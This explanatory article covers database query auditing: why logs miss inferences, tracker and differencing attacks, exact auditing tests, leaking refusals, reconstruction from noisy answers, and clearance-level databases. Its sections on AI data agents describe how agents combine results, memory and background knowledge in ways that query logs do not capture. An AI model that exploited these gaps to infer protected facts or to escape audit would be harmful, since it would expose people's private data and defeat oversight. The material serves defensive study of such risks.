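# Can query auditing limit what an AI agent infers from a database?

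## What query auditing is and what an AI agent does with a database

Query auditing means checking the queries that people and programs send to a database to find out whether someone obtained information they should not have. Hospitals, banks and government agencies all rely on some form of it. The practice developed around human users who look up particular records. A long-standing weakness is that a user can work out a forbidden fact from the answers to permitted queries. AI agents that write and run their own queries make this weakness more serious because they can send many queries quickly and combine the answers with nobody watching.

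### Tables, queries and the log

A relational database stores information in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as an employee, a trip or a payment, and each column holds one attribute of it. A query is an explicit request for data, usually a statement in the database language SQL but sometimes a search term typed into a box. The statement `select name, role from staff where office = 'Leeds'` returns the name and role of everyone in the staff table who works in Leeds.

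Access control is the rules for which users and programs may read which data. The rules can apply to a whole table or to single rows and columns. *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, the rule on electronic health information in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to limit access to people or software programs that have been granted rights, to give each user a unique name or number, and to "record and examine activity".

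A query log records who sent which query and when, though its exact contents depend on the product. pgAudit, an open-source extension that produces audit logs for the PostgreSQL database, is a useful example because its documentation lists every field. An entry can include the class of statement (a read, a write, a change of permissions), the command, the full name of the table and the text of the statement. An administrator adds the user name and the time through a prefix on each line. pgAudit logs no statements until someone chooses which classes to record, and logging the number of rows a query returned is optional. The format has no field for the returned values or the reason for the query.

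Official standards do not require an audit record to include a reason either. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces the list of audit record contents from NIST, the US standards institute: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what took part.

### Two practices called auditing

By auditing a database, most organisations mean log review, in which people or software check the query log for improper access. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, a page from the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, describes the standard version. The organisation defines "inappropriate or unusual activity", reviews its records for it at a fixed frequency, and reports the findings to staff it has named. Log review can catch a nurse who opens a neighbour's file, or an account that copies the payroll table at three in the morning, because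 the access itself is the offence and the log records it.

Disclosure auditing, which database researchers call query auditing, is a different job. It means checking, before or after the database answers, whether a set of answers reveals a protected fact. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives the example of an electrical engineering department with one female professor. Someone asks for the total salary of all the professors, then for the total salary of the male ones, and subtracts to get hers. Each request looks harmless in a log, and an auditor finds the disclosure only by doing the same subtraction. Disclosure auditing is one method of inference control, which aims to stop users from deducing protected facts from data they are allowed to read.

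Access control cannot do this work, for a reason that Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, spelled out. An operating system can split a complex operation into accesses to single files and rule on each one independently. A database has to decide whether to answer the query as a whole, and the right decision depends on what the user has already learned. They described the problem with two sets. UNKNOWN contains the data that a user must not learn, and KNOWN contains what the user knows. Every answer can enlarge KNOWN, and the user has compromised the database once

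KNOWN ∩ UNKNOWN ≠ ∅,

that is, once the two sets share a member. Because KNOWN accumulates, the test concerns cumulative disclosure, meaning what all the answers so far reveal together. KNOWN may also contain items that the database never held. This is background knowledge: whatever the reader brings along before asking anything.

Simple subtraction is enough to infer the professor's salary, but there are many other inference channels, or ways to deduce a protected fact from permitted data. *A systematic literature review of inference strategies* (Woodall and Brereton, 2010) collected 127 strategies from 63 sources.

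### What a log can and cannot answer

Someone responsible for a sensitive database might want a control to answer any of these questions:

1. What did the user read?
2. What do those reads imply, given what the user could already have known?
3. What did the user conclude?

A reader may overlook something the data plainly implies, or draw a conclusion the data does not support.

Suppose a manufacturer, Norhaven, is secretly negotiating a merger with a rival, Castell. The merger is the protected fact, and the only document that mentions it is in a folder that six people can open. An analyst elsewhere in the company has permission to read three ordinary tables.

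| Table | What the permitted rows contain |
|---|---|
| Staff | Lindqvist, head of corporate development; Osei, finance director; Tan, competition lawyer, hired in February |
| Travel | Lindqvist, Osei and Tan flew to Turin together on 3, 17 and 24 March |
| Calendar | The same three people hold a weekly meeting titled "Heron"; the board meets for three hours on 2 April, with no title |

None of the rows names Castell. The analyst happens to know that Castell has its headquarters in Turin. Three queries bring back everything in the table above, and the log, in simplified form, reads:

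```
09:14  analyst7  READ  staff     select name, role, hired from staff
09:15  analyst7  READ  travel    select name, city, day from travel
09:17  analyst7  READ  calendar  select title, day, hours, invited from calendar
```

An auditor can tell from these lines which tables and columns the analyst read. To recover the exact rows, the auditor would have to rerun the queries on the data as it stood that morning. A log reviewer would find nothing suspicious, because the analyst had permission to read all three tables and no query mentions a merger.

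To see what the reads imply, the auditor would have to join the three results and add the location of Castell's headquarters, which is in none of them. Even then, the auditor could only work out what is probably happening, because a finance director, a competition lawyer and a head of corporate development who keep visiting a rival's home city might be planning a merger, a joint venture or the settlement of a lawsuit. Denning and Schlorer already counted approximate disclosure as disclosure, and the leak is still harmful because a good guess about a merger is worth money.

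A reader cannot tell from the log what the analyst concluded, because its three lines would be the same whether the analyst was drafting next year's travel budget or about to buy Castell shares.

### How a data agent handles a request

A data agent is an AI system that plans and runs its own queries and code on a database and reports what it finds. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text that produces text in response to its context, the material it has been given at that moment. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex and Google's BigQuery among the commercial products that already work this way.

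*FDABench* (2025), a benchmark for such agents, writes the process as a loop. At step *t* the agent is in a state

*s*ₜ = (*Q*, *D*, *K*, *h*ₜ),

where *Q* is the user's question, *D* the databases, *K* the documents and other unstructured sources, and *h*ₜ the history of the task so far. From that state the model picks an action *a*ₜ, which is either a call to a tool, such as an SQL query, or the final answer. Running the tool yields an observation *o*ₜ, and the history grows:

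*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ∪ {(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)}.

The history starts empty, and the loop stops when the agent gives its final answer or reaches its step limit. Of these terms, the history matters most for auditing because every result goes into it and can shape every later action, so the agent routinely combines answers. The mechanism can be as simple as the one in *RAISE* (2025), a system for exploring SQL databases. A script checks the model's output for a tool request, executes it, and appends the result to the model's context, and the model then continues writing.

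Suppose an agent at Norhaven has the three tables, and someone innocently asks it which senior people will be hard to reach in early April and why.

| Step | What the agent does | What an ordinary database log records |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides to find out who is senior, where they travel and what fills their diaries | Nothing |
| Query | Reads the staff table, then the travel table | Account, time, statement and tables |
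| Load results | Places the returned rows in its context | At most a count of rows |
| Reason | Connects three travellers with one city, and the city with Castell | Nothing |
| Query again | Searches the calendar for those three names | A further statement, with no link to the reasoning that prompted it |
| Report | Tells the user who will be busy, with or without a remark about a merger | Nothing |

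The log covers the two querying steps. A reviewer might get a hint from the later one, since a search for exactly those three names suggests that the agent had noticed something about them. An agent that fetched the whole calendar at the start would leave no such hint. The final answer is also a poor guide to what the agent inferred, because the agent can work out that a merger is likely and leave it out of a reply about diaries. The information the agent had to reason with was its read set, which is all the rows, passages and files that entered its context during the task.

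A person sees less of this when the agent works more independently. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) describe a simple interface that turns one request into one query, which the user could read. They contrast this with more autonomous agents that choose which sources to join, retrieve more than they return, and combine results across steps that no human inspects.

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent for OpenAI's own data platform, which has more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. An employee asks a question in ordinary language, and the agent finds the tables, runs the SQL, checks the intermediate results and writes the report. If a query returns no rows because of a faulty join, the agent investigates and tries again. It can also search the web, it learns from other people's past queries which tables belong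 together, and it retrieves passages from Slack, Google Docs and Notion by semantic search, which matches text by closeness of meaning. No warehouse query fetches this material, so a log of SQL statements covers only part of what the agent reads. The agent summarises its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the query results, which gives the user more to check than a database log would.

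### What query logging takes for granted

Log review depends on assumptions that are easy to miss when the users are people looking up records. Human analysts also make these assumptions less reliable, by sharing logins or remembering last month's figures, but agents do so as part of their normal operation.

*The purpose of an analytical query is seldom clear from the log.* When a nurse opens one patient's file, the log names the patient, and a reviewer can check whether the nurse was treating that person. Analytical queries are usually harder to interpret. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), a proposal to redesign data systems around agents, gives the example of an agent that has to find out how higher tariffs on electronic goods will affect a company. The agent might begin by searching for tables whose names or contents resemble the word "electronics", and a reader of the log would see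 an interest in electronics but no mention of tariffs. The proposal would let agents go beyond SQL and say why they want an answer. This is meant to improve efficiency, since a system that can tell a rough exploration from a final calculation can save work on the exploration. An auditor also needs to know the agent's purpose, but a stated purpose would help only as far as the auditor could trust it.

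*Each query comes from an identifiable person.* The health-data rule requires a unique identifier for every user, and one of the controls on FedRAMP's page calls for proof that an individual, or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. Many data agents don't meet this standard. Wang and colleagues describe deployments in which the agent connects through one shared account that can read far more than most of its users may, so the database cannot identify the user behind a query. OpenAI's agent avoids the excess access by passing each user's own permissions through to the data. But the agent still writes the queries, so an employee may be answerable for dozens that they never read.

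An agent that keeps notes can give a user information without running a new query, so the query log for April may not show everything a user learned in April. Xu and colleagues built a memory in which their agent saves corrections and useful discoveries, either for one user or for everyone. In their example, the agent spent more than 22 minutes on a question about daily users without memory, and 1 minute 22 seconds on the same question with it. The saved items they describe are filters and definitions, which are mostly harmless, though a similar memory could hold a finding. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) makes reuse between agents a design goal. In its example, one agent turns customers' comments into embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning, and another agent uses them to connect complaints about customs with records of late shipments. Embeddings, summaries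 and memories are all derived stores, which are things that a system computes from the data and keeps.

In March, an agent at Norhaven might save a note to its memory that Lindqvist, Osei and Tan keep flying to Turin together. If someone with access to that memory asks in April whether anything is going on with Castell, the agent can combine the note with what its model learned in training about where Castell has its headquarters, and answer without querying the database.

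## Checking whether a series of statistical answers gives a value away

Totals, counts and maxima are much easier to audit than the clues to the Norhaven merger. Inferences from them follow the rules of arithmetic, whereas nobody has written down the rules that lead from three people's flights to a company's plans. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied what a set of statistical answers reveals, mainly for statistical databases, which hold records about individuals but answer questions only about groups. A census office might run one, or an employer that lets researchers query its payroll for averages.

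### Why a minimum group size fails

The obvious safeguard is to refuse any question about a very small group. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed how easily a user can get around it. The paper's example is a table of 12 people at an invented university college, with each person's sex, department, position, salary and political donations. A user knows that Dodd is a female professor of computer science and wants to find out her salary. Nobody else in the table fits that description, so the total salary of female computer science professors is her salary, and the system refuses to give it. The system also has to refuse questions about very large groups, because the user could otherwise subtract the total for everyone except Dodd from the total for everyone. So if the database has *n* records and the minimum group size is *k*, the system answers only for groups of between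 *k* and *n* − *k* people.

Suppose *k* is 2, which allows groups of 2 to 10. The user asks for the total salary of all the women (five people, $90,000), and then of all the women who are not computer science professors (four people, $75,000). The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. Subtracting overlapping totals in this way is called differencing. Denning and colleagues call the group of four other women an individual tracker.

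An individual tracker works for one target only, and the user has to know something about the target to build it. The paper's main contribution was the general tracker, a single group that lets a user work out every refused total in the database. Any group *T* of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people will do. If *C* is a group too small to ask about, and *q* stands for the total over a group, then

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(*T*) − *q*(not *T*).

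Everyone outside *C* belongs to just one of the two enlarged groups, while the members of *C* belong to both. Adding the two enlarged totals therefore counts everyone once and *C* a second time, and subtracting the total for the whole database leaves *C*. The men can serve as *T* in the example:

| Query | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |
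| Women, plus any female computer science professor | 5 | $90,000 |

The last two totals add up to $209,000 and the first two to $194,000, so Dodd earns the difference, $15,000. Every query covers at least five people.

Raising the minimum doesn't help much. A general tracker can exist only if *k* is at most a quarter of *n*, but a pair of nested groups, which Denning and colleagues call a double tracker, works when *k* is as much as a third of *n*. With *k* set to 4, the system would answer only for groups of four to eight people, but they still found Dodd's $50 donation by using the mathematics department and the professors as the pair. A restriction this severe already makes a database of little use for statistics.

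Trackers seem to be easy to find, though Denning and colleagues knew of no definitive study on real databases. If *n* is at least 4*k* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes, a general tracker must exist, so the varied data that researchers find most useful are also the most exposed. Schlorer, who invented the individual tracker, took 100 random records from a medical database and found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of them. Someone who knows ten characteristics of such a patient can find an individual tracker within 1,024 queries. Schlorer also calculated that if all the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99 percent of the possible groups are general trackers, in which case a user can find one by guessing.

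The size rule fails for the same reason as access control: it ignores what the user has already learned.

### An exact test for sums

A disclosure auditor keeps a history of the answered queries. For sums, the auditor can store it as a grid with a column for each person and a row for each query. An entry is 1 if the query covered that person and 0 if it did not. Suppose a user has asked about the salaries of three colleagues, in thousands:

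| Query | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| *x*₂ + *x*₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 130 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 120 |

Every query covers two people, yet the answers reveal all three salaries. Adding up the answers counts each person twice, so the three salaries total 360 / 2 = 180. Subtracting each answer from 180 gives the salary of the person whom that query left out. In the order of the table, these are *x*₃ = 70, *x*₁ = 50 and *x*₂ = 60.

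The general test uses two ideas from linear algebra. The unit vector for person *i*, written **e**ᵢ, is a row with 1 in that person's column and 0 everywhere else, which corresponds to asking for that person's value alone. The span of a set of rows is everything one can make by multiplying the rows by numbers and adding the results. The answers reveal person *i*'s value exactly when **e**ᵢ lies in the span of the rows. In the example,

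**e**₁ = ½(1, 1, 0) − ½(0, 1, 1) + ½(1, 0, 1),

and the same combination of the answers, ½ · 110 − ½ · 130 + ½ · 120, gives 50. With only the first two rows, every combination has the form (*a*, *a* + *b*, *b*), which is never a unit vector. The auditor could therefore answer any two of these totals and would have to refuse the remaining one.

If **e**ᵢ is not in the span, it is always possible to change person *i*'s value, along with other people's, without changing any answer, so the user can't tell which set of values is true. Take four people and the totals *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₂ + *x*₃, *x*₃ + *x*₄ and *x*₄ + *x*₁. If persons 1 and 3 each earned 10 more and persons 2 and 4 each earned 10 less, all four totals would be the same. A user can therefore know four totals about four people without being able to work out anyone's salary, whereas three totals about three people revealed every salary.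 The auditor has to check how the groups overlap, and a limit on the number of queries would be a poor substitute.

The auditor simplifies the rows by Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, and checks whether any simplified row has only one entry that is not 0. The auditor never has to keep more than *n* rows, because any further row is a combination of those already there. Each new query takes about *n*² steps, which is easily manageable for a firm with a thousand employees, but for a million people the grid could grow to a trillion entries.

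A user can also learn too much when the answers confine a value to a narrow interval without revealing it exactly. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 110 and nobody in the firm earns less than 50, both salaries lie between 50 and 60, although neither unit vector is in the span. Lu, Li and colleagues address this kind of disclosure in *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*. They use linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values that a set of constraints allows, and they update the calculation with each query to save time and storage.

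### Data that can only be 0 or 1

The linear-algebra test treats every value as a number that could be anything. Many sensitive facts are a yes or a no, such as whether someone has a disease, and then the test can miss a disclosure completely. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives this example:

*x* + *y* + *w* = 1
*y* + *z* = 1
*x* + *z* = 1

If the four unknowns can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many solutions and no value can be determined, but if they can only be 0 or 1, there is just one solution. The last two equations make *x* and *y* equal, and they can't both be 1 because the total in the top line would then be at least 2. So *x* and *y* are 0, *z* and *w* are 1, and three totals have revealed four people's values. Sometimes one total is enough. For example, a count of 2 for a group of two people means that both have the disease.

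An auditor of yes-or-no data therefore has to consider which combinations of 0s and 1s fit the answers, and this can be very hard. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000) that deciding whether a set of totals reveals anyone's value is coNP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem efficiently, and finding one would prove that P = NP. To show that the answers are safe, the auditor has to find, for each person, a set of 0s and 1s that fits all the answers but flips that person's value. Checking a proposed set is quick, but finding one may require a long search.

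The result concerns the worst case, and some families of queries are easy to check. The same three researchers gave an efficient method for queries about ranges along a single scale, such as age bands. They also found a quick test for queries about arbitrary groups. Shmatikov explains the test by supposing that every person has a counterpart with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping their values would leave every answer unchanged, so the user can't tell which of the two has the disease. An auditor who answers only while everyone has such a counterpart will never reveal a value, but will refuse some harmless queries.

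### Auditing afterwards, and auditing before each answer

An auditor can apply these tests before or after the database answers. Offline auditing checks whether the answers to a set of past queries revealed anything forbidden. It can support an investigation or a disciplinary case, but by then the user already has the information. Online auditing decides whether to answer each new query, given the earlier answers. *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) explains that online auditing grew out of offline auditing, since a method that detects disclosures might also prevent them.

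For some kinds of query, an online auditor can't simply run the offline test before each answer goes out and refuse if the test finds a disclosure, because the refusal itself gives the value away.

Maximum queries are the simplest example. The offline test for them, also from Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, first gives each person an upper limit, which is the smallest maximum among the queries that cover that person. Someone in each queried group must have the group's maximum, so if only one member's limit is that high, that member's value is the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 9 for persons 1 and 2 together, and 4 for persons 1 and 3. The upper limit is then 4 for persons 1 and 3 and 9 for person 2, so person 2 must have the 9. Either person 1 or person 3 has a 4, but the user can't tell which.

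Suppose an online auditor uses this test. A user asks for max(*a*, *b*, *c*) and receives 9, which is safe because any of the three might be the 9. The user then asks for max(*a*, *b*). If the true answer is 9, the auditor can give it, since the user still won't know whether *a* or *b* has that value. If the true answer is lower, giving it would reveal that *c* = 9, so the auditor refuses. But the auditor refuses only in that case, so a user who knows how it works can infer from the refusal that *c* = 9.

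Shmatikov credits Nissim with a version that mixes two types of query and reveals even more. The user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest of them. The auditor refuses, and the only possible reason is that all three are 5. If the largest were 8, for example, the user couldn't tell whose it was, and the auditor would have answered.

A refusal can also reveal a value when combined with a later answer. In another of the examples, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor has to stop the user from confining any value to a range one unit wide. The user asks for *d*₁ + *d*₂ and the auditor refuses. The user can infer that the two values are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100, because no other total would confine them to such a narrow range. The user then asks for *d*₂ + *d*₃. An auditor that considers only past answers allows the query and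 replies 50. Since *d*₂ can't exceed 50, *d*₁ and *d*₂ must be between 0 and 1, and *d*₃ must be between 49 and 50.

One response is to count refusals as information. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2015) proposes an auditor that works out everything each refusal reveals and considers it alongside past answers when auditing the next query. The method handles any mix of sums, maxima, minima and deviations, and treats auditing as a series of convex optimisation problems, which computers can usually solve efficiently.

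### Refusals that the user could have predicted

A cleaner solution is simulatable auditing, which is designed so that refusals carry no information. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) developed it in *Denials leak information*, building on a 2005 conference paper. An auditor is simulatable if it decides whether to answer using only the earlier queries, the earlier answers and the new query, without looking at the true answer to the new query or any other data the user has not seen. The user could have worked out the decision alone, so the user learns nothing from a refusal.

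The auditor considers every database that fits the answers so far, and refuses the new query if its answer would reveal a value in any of them. After max(*a*, *b*, *c*) = 9, one possible database has *a* = 7, *b* = 3 and *c* = 9. In that database, max(*a*, *b*) is 7, which would reveal that *c* is 9. So the auditor always refuses max(*a*, *b*), whatever the real values are, and the refusal no longer reveals *c*.

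The test for sums of unrestricted numbers uses only the rows of 0s and 1s, not the answers, so an online auditor can apply it without leaking anything through refusals.

For other queries, the auditor refuses many that would have been harmless. If *a* is the 9, the true answer to max(*a*, *b*) is also 9 and would reveal nobody's value, but the auditor refuses anyway. It refuses far more when the data have known limits. Any count of yes-or-no values could equal the size of the group, which would reveal everyone's value, so a strictly simulatable auditor that guards against this would have to refuse every count. Shmatikov suggests that for bounded data the auditor should instead consider the actual values in the database, since otherwise every set of queries looks dangerous. But then its refusals can leak information again.

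Kenthapadi and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a breach as an answer that greatly changes the probability that someone's value lies in some small interval. The auditor no longer has to refuse a query just because one possible answer would reveal everyone's value, provided that answer is unlikely enough. The auditor can estimate the risk by generating many databases that fit the past answers and checking how often the new answer would change the probabilities too much. This requires a probability distribution for the data, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that distribution is. If the user knows more about the salaries than the auditor assumed, an answer that looked harmless may be harmful.

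An auditor that refused most questions would protect the data but be useless, so the number of refusals matters. In *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) built auditors for maxima and for mixtures of maxima and minima, under both the strict and the softer definition. They also examined how often an auditor for sums has to refuse, and found that on a large database it can answer most queries.

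If the groups are random, the span of the answered questions' rows normally contains no unit vector, which would reveal one person's value, until there are almost as many independent rows as people. With 10,000 employees, the auditor could therefore give nearly 10,000 totals before refusing one. After that, it would refuse nearly every new question about a random group. Real users don't choose groups at random, and someone who keeps asking about narrow, overlapping groups will be refused much sooner.

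The low number of refusals is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly 10,000 exact totals about 10,000 people contain a great deal of information. If the values are 0s and 1s, far fewer totals can determine all of them, as when three totals revealed four values.

### Reconstructing a database from approximate answers

Instead of refusing dangerous queries, a database can answer every query with a small error. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, proved how large the errors have to be. Their database is a column of *n* secret bits, one for each person. A user can ask for the number of 1s in any group of people, and each answer may be wrong by up to *E*.

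Suppose an attacker with unlimited time asks how many 1s there are in every possible group of people, then searches for a column of 0s and 1s that fits all the answers to within *E*. The search will succeed because the true column fits. The column it finds may wrongly give some people a 1. The attacker asked about exactly that group, and its true count is 0, so the answer was at most *E*. The attacker's column fits that answer to within *E*, so the group has at most 2*E* people in it. The same reasoning applies to the people wrongly given a 0, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4*E* people in total. In a database of 10,000 people with errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 9,600 values right.

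Nobody can ask about all 2ⁿ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time. The attacker asks about roughly *n*(log *n*)² random groups, then uses linear programming to find fractions between 0 and 1, one for each person, that fit all the answers. Rounding each fraction to 0 or 1 gives the correct value for almost everyone if *E* = o(√*n*), meaning that the error grows more slowly than the square root of the number of people.

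The square root appears because mistakes in a random group partly cancel out. If a guess at the column is wrong about 2,500 of the 10,000 people, its count for a random group will typically differ from the true count by about 25. If the database's answers are accurate to within 5, a handful of queries will be enough to show that the guess is wrong. The errors in the answers must be about as large as these chance differences to make a bad guess hard to tell from a good one.

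*Research highlights*, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, calls the theorem "simple but devastating". The theorem shows that adding small errors doesn't make it safe to answer unlimited questions. For a database of 10,000 people, √*n* is 100. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 5,000, but it makes a count of 40 worthless. An organisation that limits the number of questions can add smaller errors. Differential privacy, a later approach, sets the amount of noise according to how much the answers are allowed to reveal in total.

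The theorem also shows a weakness in how auditors define disclosure. The attacker ends up with a column that is nearly all correct, but may not know which entries are wrong. An auditor who looks only for values the attacker can deduce with certainty might therefore find none, even though the attacker has the correct value for almost everyone in the database.

### What an auditor has to assume

All these methods need a fixed query language whose answers the auditor can express mathematically. A sum becomes a row of 0s and 1s, and a maximum becomes a set of upper limits. A request to summarise the complaints in a personnel file can't be translated this way. Medians and averages need their own treatment, and queries that are safe within each type may reveal a value when types are combined, as the total of 15 and the refused maximum showed. Denning and colleagues thought it unpromising to permit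 only a few simple kinds of group, because a user can add and subtract the answers for simple groups to get the answers for complicated ones.

The auditor needs a complete history of the statistics already released. If an employer publishes its total payroll for March and again for April, and one person joined in between while nobody else's pay changed, the difference is the newcomer's salary. An auditor that discards its history each month will miss this, as will one that ignores figures published in a press release. Denning and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that nobody adds or deletes records during an attack. Records in a working database change often, so the auditor has to keep the old values as well as the new ones.

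If users might pool their answers, the auditor has to treat them as one person. In the example of the three salaries, one analyst could ask for *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₂ + *x*₃ while another asks for *x*₁ + *x*₃. An auditor that kept a separate history for each account would approve all three, and the analysts could combine the answers to work out every salary. Keeping a single history for everyone prevents this, but if somebody in the finance department has already asked for two of the totals, the auditor must refuse the third to a researcher who has never used the database before. A malicious user could also ask a long series of pointless questions to make the auditor refuse other people's useful ones.

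Finally, the auditor needs a stated model of what the user already knows. The four totals in the earlier example, *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₂ + *x*₃, *x*₃ + *x*₄ and *x*₄ + *x*₁, don't let an outsider work out any single value with certainty. But if the user is person 4, who knows *x*₄, they can subtract it to get *x*₁ and *x*₃, and then work out *x*₂. The auditor can allow for this by adding the unit vector **e**₄ to the rows before the user asks anything. It can add other kinds of knowledge in the same way. For example, if everyone knows that a manager earns twice as much as an assistant, the auditor can add a row with 1 for the manager, −2 for the assistant and an answer of 0.

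This works only for facts that somebody has thought to write down and that take the form of an equation. At Norhaven, the missing fact was that Castell has its headquarters in Turin, and an auditor could not add that to the grid as a row of numbers.

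## Blocking inference in databases with several clearance levels

A logical rule can express a fact such as where Castell has its headquarters. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers working on military databases used rules like this to find and block inference channels, which let people with a low security clearance deduce facts that only people with a higher clearance may read.

### What clearance levels leave open

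A multilevel secure database gives every piece of data a level, usually unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and every user has a clearance on the same scale. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996) set out the two basic rules in the US National Computer Security Center's *NCSC Technical Report*. Under "no read up", users can read only data at or below their own level. Under "no write down", someone working at the secret level can't write to unclassified data, because people without clearance could then read what that person wrote.

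Suppose an air force wants to keep the cargo of flight 212 secret. The ground staff need to know the flight's weight, route and loading crew, so those stay unclassified.

| Table | Row | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo | Flight 212: artillery shells | Secret |
| Flights | Flight 212: 18 tonnes, to Karsholm, loaded by crew 4 | Unclassified |
| Crews | Crew 4: loads explosives only | Unclassified |

A clerk without clearance looks up the flight and then the crew, and learns that the plane is carrying explosives. The weight rules out a few boxes of signal flares. If the clerk also knows that an artillery regiment has just moved to Karsholm, shells are the obvious guess. The database enforces both rules throughout, and the clerk never queries the cargo table.

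Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues (1996) explain in *NCSC Technical Report*, the companion volume on inference, that the research institute SRI International sorted channels by how firmly the permitted data support the conclusion. In a deductive channel, the permitted data logically prove the secret. In an abductive channel, the proof needs a further assumption, such as the regiment's move. In a probabilistic channel, such as the clues to the Norhaven merger, the permitted data only make the secret more likely than some agreed limit.

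### Items that are sensitive only together

The clerk's deduction is an example of the inference problem. Databases with clearance levels also have an aggregation problem, which arises when the owner decides that a collection of items is more sensitive than any single item in it.

Sometimes the sensitive part is the link between two kinds of data. An employer may not mind staff seeing a list of names or a list of salaries, but may want to hide who earns what. The designer can put the link in a separate table at a higher clearance level and leave both lists at their current level. Ashby and colleagues regarded this kind of aggregation as a solved problem.

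They found no good general method for handling data that becomes sensitive only when many similar items are combined. Their standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which every entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Someone has to decide how many entries a person may see, and any number is hard to defend. Owners usually set such a limit to prevent an inference. For example, a report that one circuit in a communications network has failed is harmless, but a list of all the failed circuits may show an enemy which remaining one to attack. Limiting the number of reports only roughly protects the sensitive fact, which is the network's weak point.

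Even a clear limit is awkward to enforce. Suppose a collection has 1,000 records and any set of more than 300 is sensitive. The administrator could divide the records into ten blocks of 100 and let each user read three blocks, but some users will need a record from a fourth. Motro, Marks and Jajodia proposed counting the distinct rows each user has seen, so that reading a row twice doesn't count twice. Their method also counts sensitive rows that a user retrieves with a differently worded query. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1 and the building's staff list is sensitive, a request for Division A counts toward the same limit. Ashby and colleagues note that the method worked only for a single table and simple conditions.

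### Cover stories and the signal in a refusal

Clearance levels create a further problem when users add data. Blaustein and colleagues describe a clerk who registers a new supply ship called Defiant without knowing that a secret military ship already has that name. An ordinary database refuses to store two ships under one name. The clerk would learn from the refusal that a hidden Defiant exists, for much the same reason that an auditor's refusals can reveal a salary. Replacing the old row with the new one would destroy the secret record.

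Polyinstantiation avoids both outcomes by storing two rows with the same name at different levels. The clerk sees the supply ship, and a user with secret clearance sees both ships. The database also keeps the old row and adds another when a user working at a high level tries to change a low-level row. It can't write the secret value into the old row, and if it raised that row's level, users with lower clearance would see the row disappear and know that something had happened.

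An organisation can also use the extra row to tell a deliberate lie, known as a cover story. Blaustein and colleagues give a playful example:

| Flight | Route | Cargo | Level of the cargo entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 007 | Roswell to Area 51 | Weather balloon debris | Secret |
| 007 | Roswell to Area 51 | Alien spacecraft debris | Top secret |

Ground staff with secret clearance know the weight of the load and may watch it being put on the plane. If the cargo field were empty, they would suspect a top secret cargo and wonder what it was, whereas the balloon gives them an explanation.

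Polyinstantiation, which stores different rows for the same thing at different clearance levels, makes a database contradict itself. A user with high clearance who finds two rows with the same ship name may be looking at a cover story, two different ships, or a typing error. Polyinstantiation can also create extra rows. In an early version of SeaView, a research database that used it, changing a ship's objective and destination at the secret level left four rows, one for every combination of old and new values.

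Cover stories can fail too. *Inference and Cover Stories* (Binns, 1992), written for the US National Security Agency, describes a reconnaissance flight listed as a delivery of medical supplies. The story fails if other unclassified tables connect the flight to its pilot, the pilot to an organisation, and the organisation to reconnaissance. In another of Binns's examples, an unclassified table lists the specialty of a Russian-language organisation only as "Language", but the cover story itself includes the organisation's real telephone number. A reader can look up the number in the phone book, find out who works there, and see from their education records that they studied Russian.

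For flight 212, a false entry of "medical supplies" would fail as long as the crew's number stayed visible. The air force would have to invent a crew too, and the ground staff would notice when a different crew arrived.

### Searching the design for channels

A designer can look for channels before anyone uses the database. The designer starts with the schema, which is the list of tables, their columns and the links between them. A path is a route through the schema from one column to another, and its level is the highest level of any table it passes through. In the flight database, the direct path from flight to cargo is secret, but the path from flight to crew to the crew's speciality is unclassified and leads to nearly the same information.

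Ashby and colleagues trace this approach to Hinke, who in 1988 represented the data as a network of points and links and searched for a second route between two points. The search finds inferences made by following links, but misses more complicated reasoning.

Morgenstern worked from a measure of how much one item reveals about another. If *H*(*y*) is a reader's uncertainty about *y*, and *H*ₓ(*y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the reader knows *x*, then

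INFER(*x* → *y*) = (*H*(*y*) − *H*ₓ(*y*)) / *H*(*y*).

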